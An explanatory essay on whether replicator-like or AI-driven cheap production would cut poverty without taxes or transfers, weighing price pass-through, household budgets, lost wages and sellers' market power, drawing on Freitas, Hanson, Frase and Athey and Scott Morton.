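# Would very cheap automated production reduce poverty without redistribution?

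## What the question asks

A replicator, named after the devices in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is a hypothetical general-purpose machine that makes most physical goods on demand with almost no labour. In 1978 the physicist Theodore Taylor described a similar device, which he called the Santa Claus machine. It would turn rock into washing machines, teacups or starships for anyone who could supply the instructions. Poor people lack things largely because they cannot afford them, so a machine that made things for next to nothing could reduce poverty. Whether it would do so without new taxes or transfers depends more on prices and incomes than on engineering.

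Engineers have their own version of very cheap automated production. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed molecular assemblers, tiny mobile devices that would bond atoms into nearly any stable pattern. His later design was the nanofactory, a machine of desktop size or larger in which arrays of molecular tools would build objects from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, following a data file as a 3D printer does. Nobody has built one, and *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found no scientific consensus on whether anyone could, even in principle. The review also recorded Drexler's caution that the idea does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

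Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, tried to estimate the costs of the household version, assuming that nearly every home in a rich country buys one over twenty years. The machine weighs 10 kilograms, runs on piped gas and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. Running half the time for ten years, it produces about 44,000 kilograms, so a purchase price of $4,400 adds ten cents a kilogram. Feedstock adds about 70 cents, and licences, taxes and fees another 20, for a total of roughly $1 a kilogram. At the time, a good pair of shoes cost about $100 a kilogram and a good laptop about $1,000. Bread and meat cost $3 to $5 a kilogram, so their prices had much less room to fall.

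Today's AI systems and robots revive the question because, like replicators, they take labour out of production, and they may do so for services as well as goods. A language model produces text, code and designs, and a robot does particular jobs with parts and materials supplied from elsewhere. Unlike a replicator, neither turns a raw material such as propane into a finished product such as shoes.

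### From cheap production to a better-off household

Freitas remarks that cost "is not price". Marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, matters most for pricing, and it excludes one-off costs such as design. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that if small general-purpose factories in or near the home did most manufacturing, the remaining marginal costs would be energy, inputs, waste disposal, machine rental, marketing and regulation. If the machines became so cheap that they usually sat idle, as home computers do, the rental cost would nearly vanish. One-off costs would then dominate, as they already do for software and music.

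When rival sellers offer the same good, each has a reason to undercut the others, so the price buyers pay drifts down towards marginal cost. A seller with market power can keep its price above marginal cost without losing its customers to rivals. The usual measure of this gap is the markup, price divided by marginal cost. Freitas expected a markup of perhaps 440 on the nanofactory itself, since a manufacturer might charge $4,400 for a machine that cost $10 to make. Much of the difference would go to showrooms, warranties, liability insurance and lawyers rather than to profit, but the buyer would still pay it. The figure also rests on the assumption that manufacturers and governments stop household machines from making more household machines. If owners could make copies for their neighbours, a price of $4,400 would be hard to sustain.

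A household's real income is its money income divided by the price of the basket of things it buys. Cheap production therefore ends poverty only if three links hold. The price link is that the fall in cost reaches buyers as a lower price; economists call the part of the fall that reaches them pass-through. The basket link is that the cheaper goods make up a large part of what poor households buy. The income link is that those households' money income falls more slowly than the price of their basket, if it falls at all.

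Freitas's own arithmetic shows how much the result depends on which parts of the consumer basket become cheaper. In the United States in 2005, durable goods made up 12.8 percent of consumer spending, other goods 29.0 percent and services 58.2 percent. Freitas assumed that durables would become a hundred times cheaper over twenty years and other goods five times cheaper, while services would keep getting 4 percent more expensive each year. By the end, services would make up 95.5 percent of spending and durables 0.1 percent, and the overall price level would still have risen by 1.4 percent a year.

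Robots that took over services would change that result. Freitas notes that the price of services could then fall as far as the price of durables, but that human labour would by then be worth close to nothing. Machines that can supply more of what a household buys can probably also do more of its members' jobs, so whatever strengthens the basket link tends to weaken the income link.

### A household budget

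Suppose a household spends 40 percent of its money on rent, 35 percent on food and manufactured goods, and 25 percent on services. If food and manufactured goods become 90 percent cheaper and nothing else changes, what the household used to buy for $100 now costs $40 for rent, $25 for services, and $3.50 for food and manufactured goods. The total is $68.50, and 100 divided by 68.5 is 1.46, so the household's real income has risen by 46 percent.

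Suppose the same machines also reduce the household's money income by 40 percent. It then has $60 to spend on a basket that costs $68.50, so it is about 12 percent poorer than before. Even if the goods the machines make were free, the basket would cost $65, only 35 percent less than it did originally and still more than the household has.

In general, if goods that make up a fraction *s* of a household's budget fall in price by a fraction *c*, and its money income falls by a fraction *m*, its real income is multiplied by (1 − *m*) / (1 − *sc*). The household gains only if *sc* is larger than *m*. Here *sc* is 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315, so the household is worse off only if it loses more than 31.5 percent of its money income.

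Official figures provide a check on the round numbers for the United States. The poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $35,046 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025). Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, writing for the same agency, report the change in each category of that spending since 2023 in dollars and percent. Those changes imply approximate shares of 42 percent for housing, 16 for food, 15 for transport, 10 for health care and 3 for clothing.

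How much of this a replicator could make is a matter of judgement. A wide count includes all food, transport and clothing, or 34 percent of spending. That covers restaurant service, car insurance and bus fares, which a replicator couldn't make, and omits furniture, which it could make but which the agency files under housing. A narrow count includes only clothing and groceries, or 14 percent of spending. Groceries alone are $3,843, or 11 percent, according to the *Expenditures* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's database.

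| Budget | Share that becomes 90% cheaper | New cost of the old basket | Real income if money income holds | Real income if money income falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 35% | 68.5% | +46% | −12% |
| Poorest fifth, wide count | 34% | 69% | +44% | −14% |
| Poorest fifth, narrow count | 14% | 87% | +14% | −31% |

The wide count is fairer for a machine as capable as the one Freitas imagined, which could build a car, and it is close to the round-number budget. A machine that made only simple goods and basic food would produce a gain about a third as large, and a 13 percent fall in a household's money income would cancel it.

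The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026) puts food at 33.0 percent of the poorest fifth's pre-tax income in 2024, about double its share of their spending. Both percentages are based on around $5,500 of food spending, but they differ because these households spend much more than their recorded income. In 2025 they spent $37,935 and had a recorded income of $18,125, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Spending is the better base here because a lower price saves a household money only on what it buys.

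The averages also cover very different people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quintiles of income before taxes*, a table for 2021, shows 0.4 earners per household in the poorest fifth, against 2.1 in the richest. A pensioner in the poorest fifth has few wages to lose and might get the full benefit of lower prices, while a low-paid worker might lose nearly all their income. Housing costs vary widely too. Rent took 15.2 percent of the poorest fifth's spending on average, but only 55 percent of the households were renters, so the typical renter's share was well above the average.

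These sums somewhat understate the gain by holding the basket fixed, since households would buy more of whatever became cheap. They also hold rent fixed, which may overstate the gain. The sums apply to a rich country. In a country where a poor household spends 70 percent of its money on food and manufactured goods, the same 90 percent fall in their prices would cut the cost of the basket to 37 percent of what it was and raise real income by 170 percent.

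### What counts as poverty, and as redistribution

The definition of poverty determines whether a household with 44 percent more real income is still poor. Absolute poverty means living below a fixed standard of consumption, such as the World Bank's international poverty line. Relative poverty means living on less than a set fraction of the typical income in one's society, and the European Union commonly uses 60 percent of the median.

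Falling prices affect these two measures differently. Suppose a household earns $20,000 a year in a country where the typical income is $50,000 and the relative poverty line is $30,000. If every price halves, the household can buy twice as much and may well rise out of absolute poverty. But everyone else can buy twice as much too, so the household still has 40 percent of the typical income and is still relatively poor.

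Relative poverty can also fall without making poor people better off. If automation cut the typical income to $30,000 while our household's income stayed at $20,000, the poverty line would drop to $18,000, and the household would no longer count as poor even though it could buy no more than before. A replicator might also abolish absolute poverty while leaving relative poverty unchanged. Someone who cares mainly about hunger and cold should weigh that outcome differently from someone who cares about the income gap between neighbours.

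Redistribution here means taxes and transfers, in money or in kind. A cash grant paid out of taxes is redistribution, and so is a replicator that the government buys for every household. Rules on patents and competition do not count, because they involve no new tax or benefit, even though shortening patents or breaking up a dominant seller could lower prices and shift a good deal of income from sellers to buyers. So if cheap production ended poverty only after the government reformed patent law, it would still have done so without redistribution.

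Poor households already live partly on transfers. American figures for pre-tax income include Social Security, public assistance and food stamps, and in 2021 the tax system raised the poorest fifth's income from $13,165 to $15,909. The useful question is therefore what cheap production would do with no redistribution beyond what already exists.

By that standard, Freitas's scenario does not test cheap production alone, because the fairly calm transition Freitas forecast depends on government grants. Freitas estimated that up to 40 percent of workers could face stagnant wages, job loss or retraining, and expected the government to support them with grants of $200 billion to $380 billion a year. The money would be newly created instead of raised in taxes, but the grants would still be transfers.

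### Four positions

People mostly disagree about which link between cheap production and lower poverty would break. Optimists, whose position is close to the entrepreneur Elon Musk's forecasts of abundance, think falling costs are enough, because competition would lower prices and cheaper goods would raise real incomes by more than lost wages would reduce them. Some critics argue that sellers with market power, such as the owners of designs, patents or technical standards, would keep prices high however little the goods cost to make. Others expect land and other scarce goods to absorb the gains. Households would use what they saved on shoes and furniture to bid up the price of well-located homes, and the owners would collect the money as scarcity rent, the income from owning something whose supply nobody can expand. A third group of critics argues that people who own no capital would lose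 their income once machines did their work, and so might be unable to afford even very cheap goods.

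## The case that cheap production would be enough

In July 2026 the programmer Victor Taelin argued that if AI drives the value of everyone's work to zero, it will also drive the cost of everything to zero, so nobody will need a basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to every citizen. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made much the same claim on 25 January 2025, in a post that Benzinga reproduced. He wrote that if AI made wages crash, productivity would have to soar, prices would "crash to near zero", and people could buy what they wanted "for pennies".

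The argument is easiest to accept for software. A program costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all of its cost is programmers' pay. If an AI system can write an equally good program for a few cents of electricity, programmers lose that income, but anyone who wants a program can have one for a few cents.

Taelin then moves from software to a seemingly harder case, physical goods, with a wooden table as the example. A tree in a forest is cheap. Most of the table's price pays people to fell the tree, saw and haul the wood, and make and sell the table. Other people were paid to make the saws and lorries. If robots did all these jobs, there would be no wages to pay at any stage. Taelin concedes that atoms are different from code. This is an important concession, because robots also need energy to saw wood, and somebody may own the forest.

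Suppose a coat sells for $25, which covers an hour of sewing at $20 and $5 worth of cloth and energy. Once a machine can do an hour's worth of sewing for $2, nobody will pay a person more than $2 to do it. How much of a coat a person can buy with that hour's pay then depends on the price of the cloth and energy.

| Pay for an hour's sewing | Price of a coat if cloth and energy stay at $5 | Coats an hour's pay buys | Price of a coat if cloth and energy fall in step | Coats an hour's pay buys |
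|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $25 | 0.80 | $25 | 0.80 |
| $2 | $7 | 0.29 | $2.50 | 0.80 |
| $0.20 | $5.20 | 0.04 | $0.25 | 0.80 |

If a good takes *a* hours of work at a wage *w*, plus other costs *m*, its price is *aw* + *m*, and an hour's pay buys *w* / (*aw* + *m*) of it. That amount stays the same if *m* falls in proportion to *w*, but approaches zero along with the wage if *m* is fixed. Taelin's argument therefore holds to the extent that the other costs are labour costs from an earlier stage of production, and fails to the extent that they are payments for something scarce.

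Even if wages and prices all fall at the same rate, the coat-maker can buy only as much as before. People with savings or a pension fixed in money do far better, since $25 in the bank now buys a hundred coats. People who live on wages gain only if some prices fall further than their pay, perhaps because people remain better than machines at certain jobs. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning have derived conditions under which the average worker's real wage would rise. But the coat-maker also needs someone to buy an hour of sewing, and there may be no buyer if machines sew better as well as more cheaply.

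### What the engineers expected goods to cost

Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit came to a similar conclusion by adding up the costs of production. Their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991) separates the costs of developing each kind of product, such as design and regulatory approval, from the costs of making each unit. They expected that building a material would take about as much energy as burning the same weight of wood or coal releases. At the electricity prices of the time, that energy would cost roughly a dollar per kilogram of material.

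The raw materials would be bulk chemicals costing tens of cents a kilogram. The equipment might cost a few dollars a kilogram and produce thousands of kilograms of goods, so it would add little to the price. Production would need almost no labour; two people run the book's imaginary plant, Desert Rose Industries. Because the materials would be stronger, the products would often weigh a fraction of what they replaced. They could be "as inexpensive as potatoes".

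These are estimates of marginal cost. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought that large production runs could make design cheap per unit, but called the costs of design, regulation and insurance "beyond predicting". They worried that American law tended to block small new risks even when people went on suffering larger old ones. Clothing and housing, they wrote, could become inexpensive "unless we do something to keep them costly". This exception is large because design, regulation and insurance make up most of the remaining cost once energy, materials and labour are cheap.

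The same pattern appears in Freitas's estimate of about $1 a kilogram. Even if energy and materials became free, the machine and fees would keep the cost at about 30 cents. If electricity cost a hundredth of what Freitas assumed, goods made from acetylene gas would still cost about 32 cents a kilogram. Better engineering would not remove two-thirds of that 30 cents, which consists of charges imposed by laws, lenders and owners of designs.

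Freitas was also more cautious than Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit about housing. An ordinary house already costs about $1 a kilogram to build, so a nanofactory would save money only by using less material. Stronger materials might cut both the weight and the building cost by a factor of ten. Freitas expected buyers to spend some of the saving on larger and more elaborate houses.

### Why prices would follow costs

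Competition pushes prices towards marginal cost only if rivals can enter the market, and a replicator would make that much easier. A new shoemaker ordinarily needs a factory, a workforce and suppliers, but someone who owned a replicator would need only the design. According to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis made a similar point to Musk in March 2026, saying that many people would start companies and that their competition would push prices down faster.

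Designs are hard to keep exclusive. A data file costs nothing to copy, competitors can buy a product and take it apart, and patents usually expire after twenty years. An AI system that could design a decent shoe would also make it cheaper to create a new design from scratch. Freitas expected the designs for basic nutrition to enter the public domain, and the prices of most basic goods to approach the cost of making them plus fees.

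The price of a plentiful material can fall a long way when a new process makes it cheap to produce, as happened with aluminium. In 1884, Freitas notes, aluminium sold for $16 a pound and people made fine tableware out of it. The Hall process, which uses electricity to extract the metal, arrived in 1886, and by 1914 the price had fallen almost 99 percent, to 19 cents. The economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the gains from their innovations also gives the optimists some broader support.

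A machine that can copy itself would be harder still to keep scarce. Freitas's nanofactory could build another in ten hours if nothing stopped it. If every copy did the same, one machine would become nearly 17 million in ten days, given enough feedstock. The first owner might charge a great deal for the first few copies, because each buyer could then make more, but the price would soon fall.

Freitas drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thought companies would refuse to sell such a machine and would resist it "by all possible means", because it would destroy its maker's future sales and threaten those of every other manufacturer. Governments would have their own reason to help these companies, since a machine without locks could also make weapons. Farming offers a precedent for both sides. Crops copy themselves, and competition has made many of them cheap commodities, yet large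 agricultural companies survive partly by selling farmers new seed every season.

Manufacturers and governments would have to keep every machine locked to prove the optimists wrong, because a single unlocked machine could be enough for cheap copies to spread. Even so, the copies would spread only if somebody broke the locks and the authorities could not stop people from using the unlocked machines.

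### Why lower prices are not the same as higher incomes

Freitas mainly asked whether nanofactories would cause deflation, a general fall in prices, and concluded that it would depend on how quickly people adopted them. If households adopted the machines over twenty years, inflation would merely slow. If they did so over ten years, prices would fall by 0.8 percent a year. If everyone got a machine within one year, prices would fall by 33.5 percent, about as much as American consumer prices fell between 1920 and 1933.

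These figures do not show how well off anyone would be, because that also depends on income. In the twenty-year case, the original basket of goods and services costs 34 percent more at the end than at the start. At those prices, a household whose money income grew by 4 percent a year would be 64 percent better off, while one whose money income did not change would be 25 percent worse off.

Deflation can also occur without any gain in production. If the amount of money in an economy halved, and every price and wage eventually halved with it, an hour's work would buy as much as before. But debts would not shrink. A household that earned $20,000 and owed $10,000 would now earn $10,000 and still owe $10,000, so it would be worse off even though prices had halved.

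Governments can also offset a fall in the average price level. In Freitas's twenty-year case, grants to displaced workers of $200 billion a year, the lower figure, would be enough to cancel the effect on inflation. Shoes would still become far cheaper relative to haircuts, but the average price would rise as fast as before.

Freitas saw one way for cheap goods to raise wages. People who could meet their basic needs for very little money might be less willing to take unpleasant jobs, so employers might have to pay more to fill those jobs. This would raise wages only where employers still needed human workers.

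### Musk's "universal high income"

Musk's forecasts resemble this argument, and he came close to making it in a January 2026 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Diamandis asked him how a "universal high income" would work, and said it was not a matter of taxing and redistributing. Musk's best guess was that "prices will drop" as output grew faster than the money supply, though he admitted he didn't have it all figured out. Diamandis later asked whether the government would tax companies' profits and hand out the money, since somebody had to be able to buy what the machines made. Musk replied that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement, because it wouldn't matter in ten or twenty years.

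By March Musk was describing a cash transfer. Wallstreetcn reported that he told Diamandis's Abundance Summit that universal income basically meant giving people money, and that prices would fall anyway because output would grow much faster than the money supply. On 17 April he called for "checks issued by the Federal government" to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June he proposed that the Treasury send people money directly, an idea the Miami Herald examined in *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*.

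Musk's plan would redistribute even if it needed no new tax. Suppose output doubles while the money supply stays the same. Prices halve, and everyone gains in proportion to the money they have. If the government instead doubles the money supply by sending people cheques, prices stay the same and the gain goes to those who receive the cheques. Musk may be right that such payments would not cause inflation, but someone with no wages would be living on the payments, and cheap goods would only let that money buy more.

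Other prominent forecasters of abundance also rely on some form of redistribution. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support, which taxes on companies or capital gains could finance. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, now doubts that fixed cash payments would be enough and favours giving citizens a share of the wealth AI creates.

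Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. The investor Vinod Khosla replied in July 2026 that this would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla supports a basic income and has warned that falling prices could deepen inequality (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

Taelin, Andreessen in 2025 and Diamandis in January 2026 are clearer examples of the view that cheap production would be enough. Andreessen has since said that stories about AI destroying jobs "are all fake", according to Common Dreams. This is compatible with his 2025 post, which described what would happen if wages crashed but did not predict that they would.

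### What the argument depends on

The argument requires competition, or at least the threat of it, in everything poor households need. A patented medicine or a locked machine could keep one important price high while others fell. Regulation could do the same. Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's complaint that prices were rising quickly in health care, education, child care and construction, and that AI was "already illegal across most of the economy". Changing those rules would not count as redistribution, but it would take more than cheap machines.

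The argument also requires that few important goods stay scarce. Musk has said that everyone could have a penthouse, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. But penthouses would stay scarce however many towers robots built, because each tower has only one top floor. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Saylor, the founder of the software firm Strategy, accepts that necessities might become nearly free but told an interviewer that not everybody would get a house in the Hamptons, a wealthy seaside area near New York. Ordinary housing within reach of work, schools and relatives also takes land, and a shortage of it is a more serious problem than a shortage of beach houses, which nobody needs to escape poverty.

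Finally, household incomes must fall no faster than the prices of what households buy. If everything became 90 percent cheaper, a worker who kept a fifth of their old pay could buy twice as much as before, while one who lost all of it could buy nothing. Supporting a worker with no income might not take much money. Freitas estimated that a person in a rich country uses about 400 kilograms of food and other non-durable goods a year, which would cost $400 at $1 a kilogram. Relatives or charities could probably provide that much, but it would not cover the rent.

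## The case that powerful sellers would keep prices high

The optimists' argument depends on rivals being able to offer the same goods for less. Critics reply that somebody would control the machines, the designs or an input that every producer needs, and could charge a high price for it. Hanson's scenarios show where such control might come from. They start with a modest advance in manufacturing and add one assumption at a time until they reach a machine much like the replicator.

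In the mildest scenario, manufacturers can place some atoms where they want, which may make computers and sensors cheaper. General-purpose plants then displace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors. The specialised devices were faster and used less energy, but mass production made computers cheap, and programming a computer was usually easier than building a new device for each task. Next, small plants in or near homes take over most manufacturing. These plants then become so cheap that they usually sit idle, and finally they can copy themselves in much less than a year. Hanson thought the milder scenarios were more likely but the radical ones would matter more.

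### Standards and lifestyle packages

Market power becomes a serious problem once households have their own automated plants and most of a product's cost is one-off spending on design, marketing and regulatory approval. Some markup on such goods is unavoidable. If a chair design costs $1 million and 100,000 households use it, each must pay $10 on top of the cost of materials for the designer to break even. Market power determines how much more than $10 the designer can charge.

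Hanson expected any company that owned the standards for home manufacturing plants to hold "a commanding position in the economy", as Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers. A standard is hard to dislodge because a design file written for one kind of machine may not run on another. Designers write for the machine most households own, which gives other households more reason to buy it. A rival with a better machine would have to win over designers and households at once. So every shoe designer might have to pay the same company to reach customers, even if anyone with a replicator could go into the shoe business, as the optimists say.

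Hanson also suggested that sellers might offer households "a few lifestyle packages costing most of their income". Each package would entitle a household to use a wide range of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars, but the household would pay separately for materials and energy. Cable television companies already sell channels in packages.

Sellers can extract more money by bundling products than by pricing them separately. Suppose one household would pay $80 a month for clothing designs and $20 for furniture designs, while its neighbour would pay $20 and $80. A seller who charges $80 for each collection sells one of each and earns $160. If the seller offers only a package at $100, both households buy it and the seller earns $200, but neither household is better off than if it had bought nothing. Bundling works here because the households prefer different collections and an extra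 copy costs almost nothing. If the first household valued both collections at $80 and the second valued both at $20, the package would earn no more than separate prices.

Hanson named two further requirements, and both would be hard to meet. The owners of thousands of designs would have to merge or coordinate, and stop customers from sharing the designs. A cruise line can sell unlimited food because passengers can't easily pass it to people on shore, but neighbours with replicators could swap the design files. Packages would also compete with one another and with free designs, so sellers could take most of a household's income only if the free designs were poor or the law kept people from using them.

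### Paying for the machine and for the pattern

*Anti-Star Trek* (Frase 2010), an essay by the sociologist Peter Frase, imagines a society where the law keeps prices high even though replicators exist and energy is free. Patents and copyright remain in force. A household buys its replicator from a company under a licence that forbids using it to make another one. Each time the household makes something, such as a cup of tea, it also pays whoever owns the pattern. Self-copying machines would not lower prices in this society unless people were willing to break the law, as online file-sharers did.

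Frase did not think the arrangement would work smoothly, because people need an income to pay the fees. There would be work for designers, lawyers, marketers and guards, but probably too little, and machines might take much of that as well. The companies as a group would gain if somebody taxed their profits and gave the money to their customers, but each company would rather leave the others to pay. Sellers may therefore be ruined if they all charge high prices, even though one seller could profit from doing so.

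In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?*, Hanson replied that people would need an income only for the latest designs, since they could use old or donated ones. He also thought that the search for better designs could absorb practically unlimited labour, and that the people who did this work deserved to be paid. The point about old designs matters most for poverty, because twenty-year-old patterns for coats, beds and saucepans would meet most of a poor household's need for those things, however much the newest versions cost.

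Frase objected to designers collecting a fee every time anyone used a good idea, when they could be rewarded for it once. *Anti-Star Trek Revisited* (Frase, 2011) also answers readers who had pointed out that copyrights expire. It argues that laws can change, "especially when powerful rentier interests want them to". Rentiers are people who live off what they own. The disagreement is therefore partly political, since it depends on whether governments would let good basic designs become free and stay free.

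ETC Group (2005), a campaign organisation, argued that patent owners and those able to pay licence fees would determine access to nanotechnology and its price. It noted that world trade rules then required even the least developed countries to enforce nanotechnology patents by 2006. IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, which draws on analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, predicted that molecular factories would create trillions of dollars of abundance "and a vicious scramble to own it".

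*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006) considers how a profit-seeking company with the first nanofactory should behave. It concludes that very high prices would be a mistake because they would attract rivals and regulators. The company should keep its prices fairly low and make its costs look high. It could keep spending openly on nanofactory research after it had secretly succeeded, and hire many of the experts a rival would need. Broad patents could delay competitors for a few months even if courts later overturned them. The company would sell cheaper versions of each product in poorer regions, with location sensors to stop them from working elsewhere.

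Poor households would do better under that forecast than under Hanson's packages, because a company that can charge each region a different price has a reason to serve the poor regions. The price would still depend on what people could pay, not on what the goods cost to make. *Corporate Cornucopia* also expresses doubt that home manufacturing would bring fierce price competition, noting that such competition is rare in shops today, even for bottled water and out-of-copyright works.

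### A country that imports its AI

Frase's two payments, one for the machine and one for each use, also appear in a formal economic model. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The country has two sectors, and neither sells abroad. Sector A relies on human labour. Sector B can use AI and consists of many firms with slightly different products.

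Without AI, a firm in B employs both skilled and unskilled workers, but with it the firm needs only skilled ones. Each firm adopts AI either fully or not at all. When all of them adopt it, every unskilled worker in B has to find work in A. Each additional worker there adds less to output than the one before, so the unskilled wage falls.

The supplier charges each firm an access fee and a usage fee on every unit the firm produces, and both fees leave the country. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit, and the firm adds its own markup on top. The access fee makes it more expensive to be in business, so fewer firms survive and buyers have fewer products to choose from.

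Suppose a unit of B takes one hour of skilled work at $30 an hour and two hours of unskilled work at $15 an hour. If AI can replace the unskilled work, the first firm would pay up to $30 a unit for it. But once every firm has adopted AI and the displaced workers have crowded into A, their wage might fall to $10 an hour. Any firm could then hire them back for $20 a unit, so the AI supplier cannot charge more than that.

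Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. It covers both fees together, because a firm that goes back to human workers stops paying both. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

*k* × (*F* / (*F* + *φ*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)) − *h*

Here *k* is the cost of making a unit without AI at the new wages, and *h* is the cost of the skilled labour firms still need with AI. *φ* is the access fee, *F* is a firm's other fixed costs, and *σ* measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. In the example *k* is $50 and *h* is $30, so with no access fee the limit is $20. If *σ* is 2 and *φ* is a quarter of *F*, the term in brackets is 0.8 and the limit falls to $10.

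The table works through the example. When *σ* is 2, firms in B charge twice their unit cost. Households spend half their money on each sector, and for simplicity the skilled wage, the price of A and national income stay fixed. Like the model, the last column counts a narrower choice of products as a loss.

| Situation | Unit cost in B | Price in B | Unskilled wage | Unskilled real wage compared with no AI |
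|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $60 | $120 | $15 | – |
| AI almost free | $30 | $60 | $10 | −6% |
| Usage fee of $20 | $50 | $100 | $10 | −27% |
| Usage fee capped at $10, access fee added | $40 | $80, with a fifth fewer firms | $10 | −27% |

The last row shows why Athey and Scott Morton want regulators to control both fees. If a regulator caps only the usage fee, the supplier can raise the access fee until firms are again about to go back to human workers. Prices fall by a fifth, but a fifth of the firms also close, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. They cancel at every point on the frontier as long as wages and national income stay the same.

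This exact cancellation depends on how much buyers value variety. A household that can barely afford one coat probably cares more about the coat's price than the number of styles in the shop. A cap on the usage fee alone might therefore help poor households more than the model implies, although the supplier would still collect its profit.

Buyers still have some protection, because even a monopolist has to make AI cheaper than the old method. In the example, the price falls from $120 to $100. But a 17 percent fall does little for a household that is also losing income. If the goods that become cheaper make up 35 percent of its budget, a 6 percent cut in its money income would cancel the gain. If those goods became 90 percent cheaper, it would take a 31.5 percent cut.

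A country's threat to go back to its old producers may protect it less over time. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a country may lose skills and supply chains that are expensive to rebuild. Once the old workshops have closed and their workers have forgotten the trade, the threat is less convincing, and the supplier can charge more.

### When market power harms displaced workers twice

In the table, displaced workers lose 6 percent of their real wage when AI arrives at a very low price, and much more when the supplier raises the price. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". It is surprising because a higher price for a machine usually helps the workers who compete with it, since employers buy fewer machines and hire more people.

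The usual rule fails here because adoption is all or nothing. Raising the usage fee from $5 to $15 doesn't bring back any unskilled jobs in B, because AI is still cheaper than hiring people. It only makes B's products more expensive and reduces the number of firms.

Displaced workers may gain something when B shrinks, because some of its skilled workers move to A, where they may make unskilled workers more productive and so raise the unskilled wage. The size of this benefit depends on how easily one kind of worker can do the other's job in A. If the two are almost interchangeable, the benefit disappears and both groups lose. In that case, a fee increase that adds 10 percent to costs in B reduces real wages by about 5 percent when B accounts for half of spending. If A needs skilled and unskilled workers in fixed proportions, the unskilled may lose less or even gain.

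Double harm is harder to produce in a simpler version of the model, where both sectors sell at fixed world prices. In that version, cheaper AI always raises national income, and a higher AI price usually helps the workers whom AI has hurt. A higher price can hurt them again only if AI's effect changes as it gets cheaper, for example if it replaces mainly unskilled workers at a moderate price and skilled workers too at a very low one. Double harm therefore depends heavily on whether firms can mix people and AI, and on whether domestic prices can rise. The assumption that firms must use either people or AI fits a replicator that makes a whole shoe fairly well, but not an AI system that takes over a few of an office worker's tasks.

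Athey and Scott Morton use this argument to answer the economist William Nordhaus, who expected capital to end up with almost all of national income. Nordhaus thought workers would still do well because the "crumbs" left to them would grow at a phenomenal rate. Athey and Scott Morton ask whether workers would benefit from that growth if the things capital produces stayed expensive.

This does not refute Nordhaus's arithmetic, because if workers' pay is growing quickly after adjusting for prices, the things they buy have by definition become easier to afford. The reply targets an assumption that Athey and Scott Morton find in many growth models and popular forecasts, that AI will deliver cheap goods and services in abundance. A small share of a huge output provides a good income if prices follow costs, but a much worse one if a monopolist sets them.

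### Control of a single input

The economist Justin Wolfers argued on the Prof G Markets podcast that competition among AI companies might not solve the problem if they all depended on one supplier. Aussienomics quotes his remarks in *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*. If many companies sell equally good AI, Wolfers said, its price falls to marginal cost and the AI companies do not get rich. If one company's model is far better than the rest, that company can charge $499 a week for a system that replaces a worker paid $500, so the employer saves only $1.

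Athey and Scott Morton's frontier shows that a price of $499 would not last. If thousands of displaced workers competed for other jobs and the going wage fell to $300, an employer could threaten to rehire at that wage, and the AI company would have to charge less than $300. Its price would fall only because wages had fallen, so the customers' gain would come largely out of the workers' pay.

Wolfers then supposed that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic kept competing but all needed chips from Nvidia. Nvidia could quadruple its prices and collect the profit that the AI companies had lost to competition. Athey and Scott Morton likewise warn that one bottleneck can keep final prices high. Besides chips, they list the models, data that only established firms hold, and the phone systems and office software through which AI reaches its users. A replicator economy could also have bottlenecks,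 such as a patented molecular tool or a company that controlled the feedstock. *Corporate Cornucopia* imagines the first company claiming enough sunlight to supply the world's energy, and then benefiting from environmental laws that stop rivals from tapping more.

Aussienomics calls Wolfers's story unrealistic. Running AI is not free, it often works alongside people instead of replacing them, and Nvidia already faces rivals such as Google and Groq. Bottlenecks would move from chips to energy to data centres, so no single firm could come close to receiving all national income. This is a good answer to Wolfers's most extreme claim, but buyers pay the markup whoever receives it. They benefit only if new suppliers remove each bottleneck faster than the next one forms.

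Governments can try to speed this up with competition law or price regulation, but lower profits may weaken the incentive to invent. Wolfers acknowledges this difficulty, as do Athey and Scott Morton, but the model does not include it, and it remains a question for later research.

### If the profits stay in the country

Athey and Scott Morton's results depend on the assumption that AI fees leave the country, which fits a country that buys all its AI from abroad. They argue that the assumption is also a useful approximation when the supplier is domestic but its profits do not circulate widely. A household that owns no shares may be little better off paying a domestic monopolist than a foreign one.

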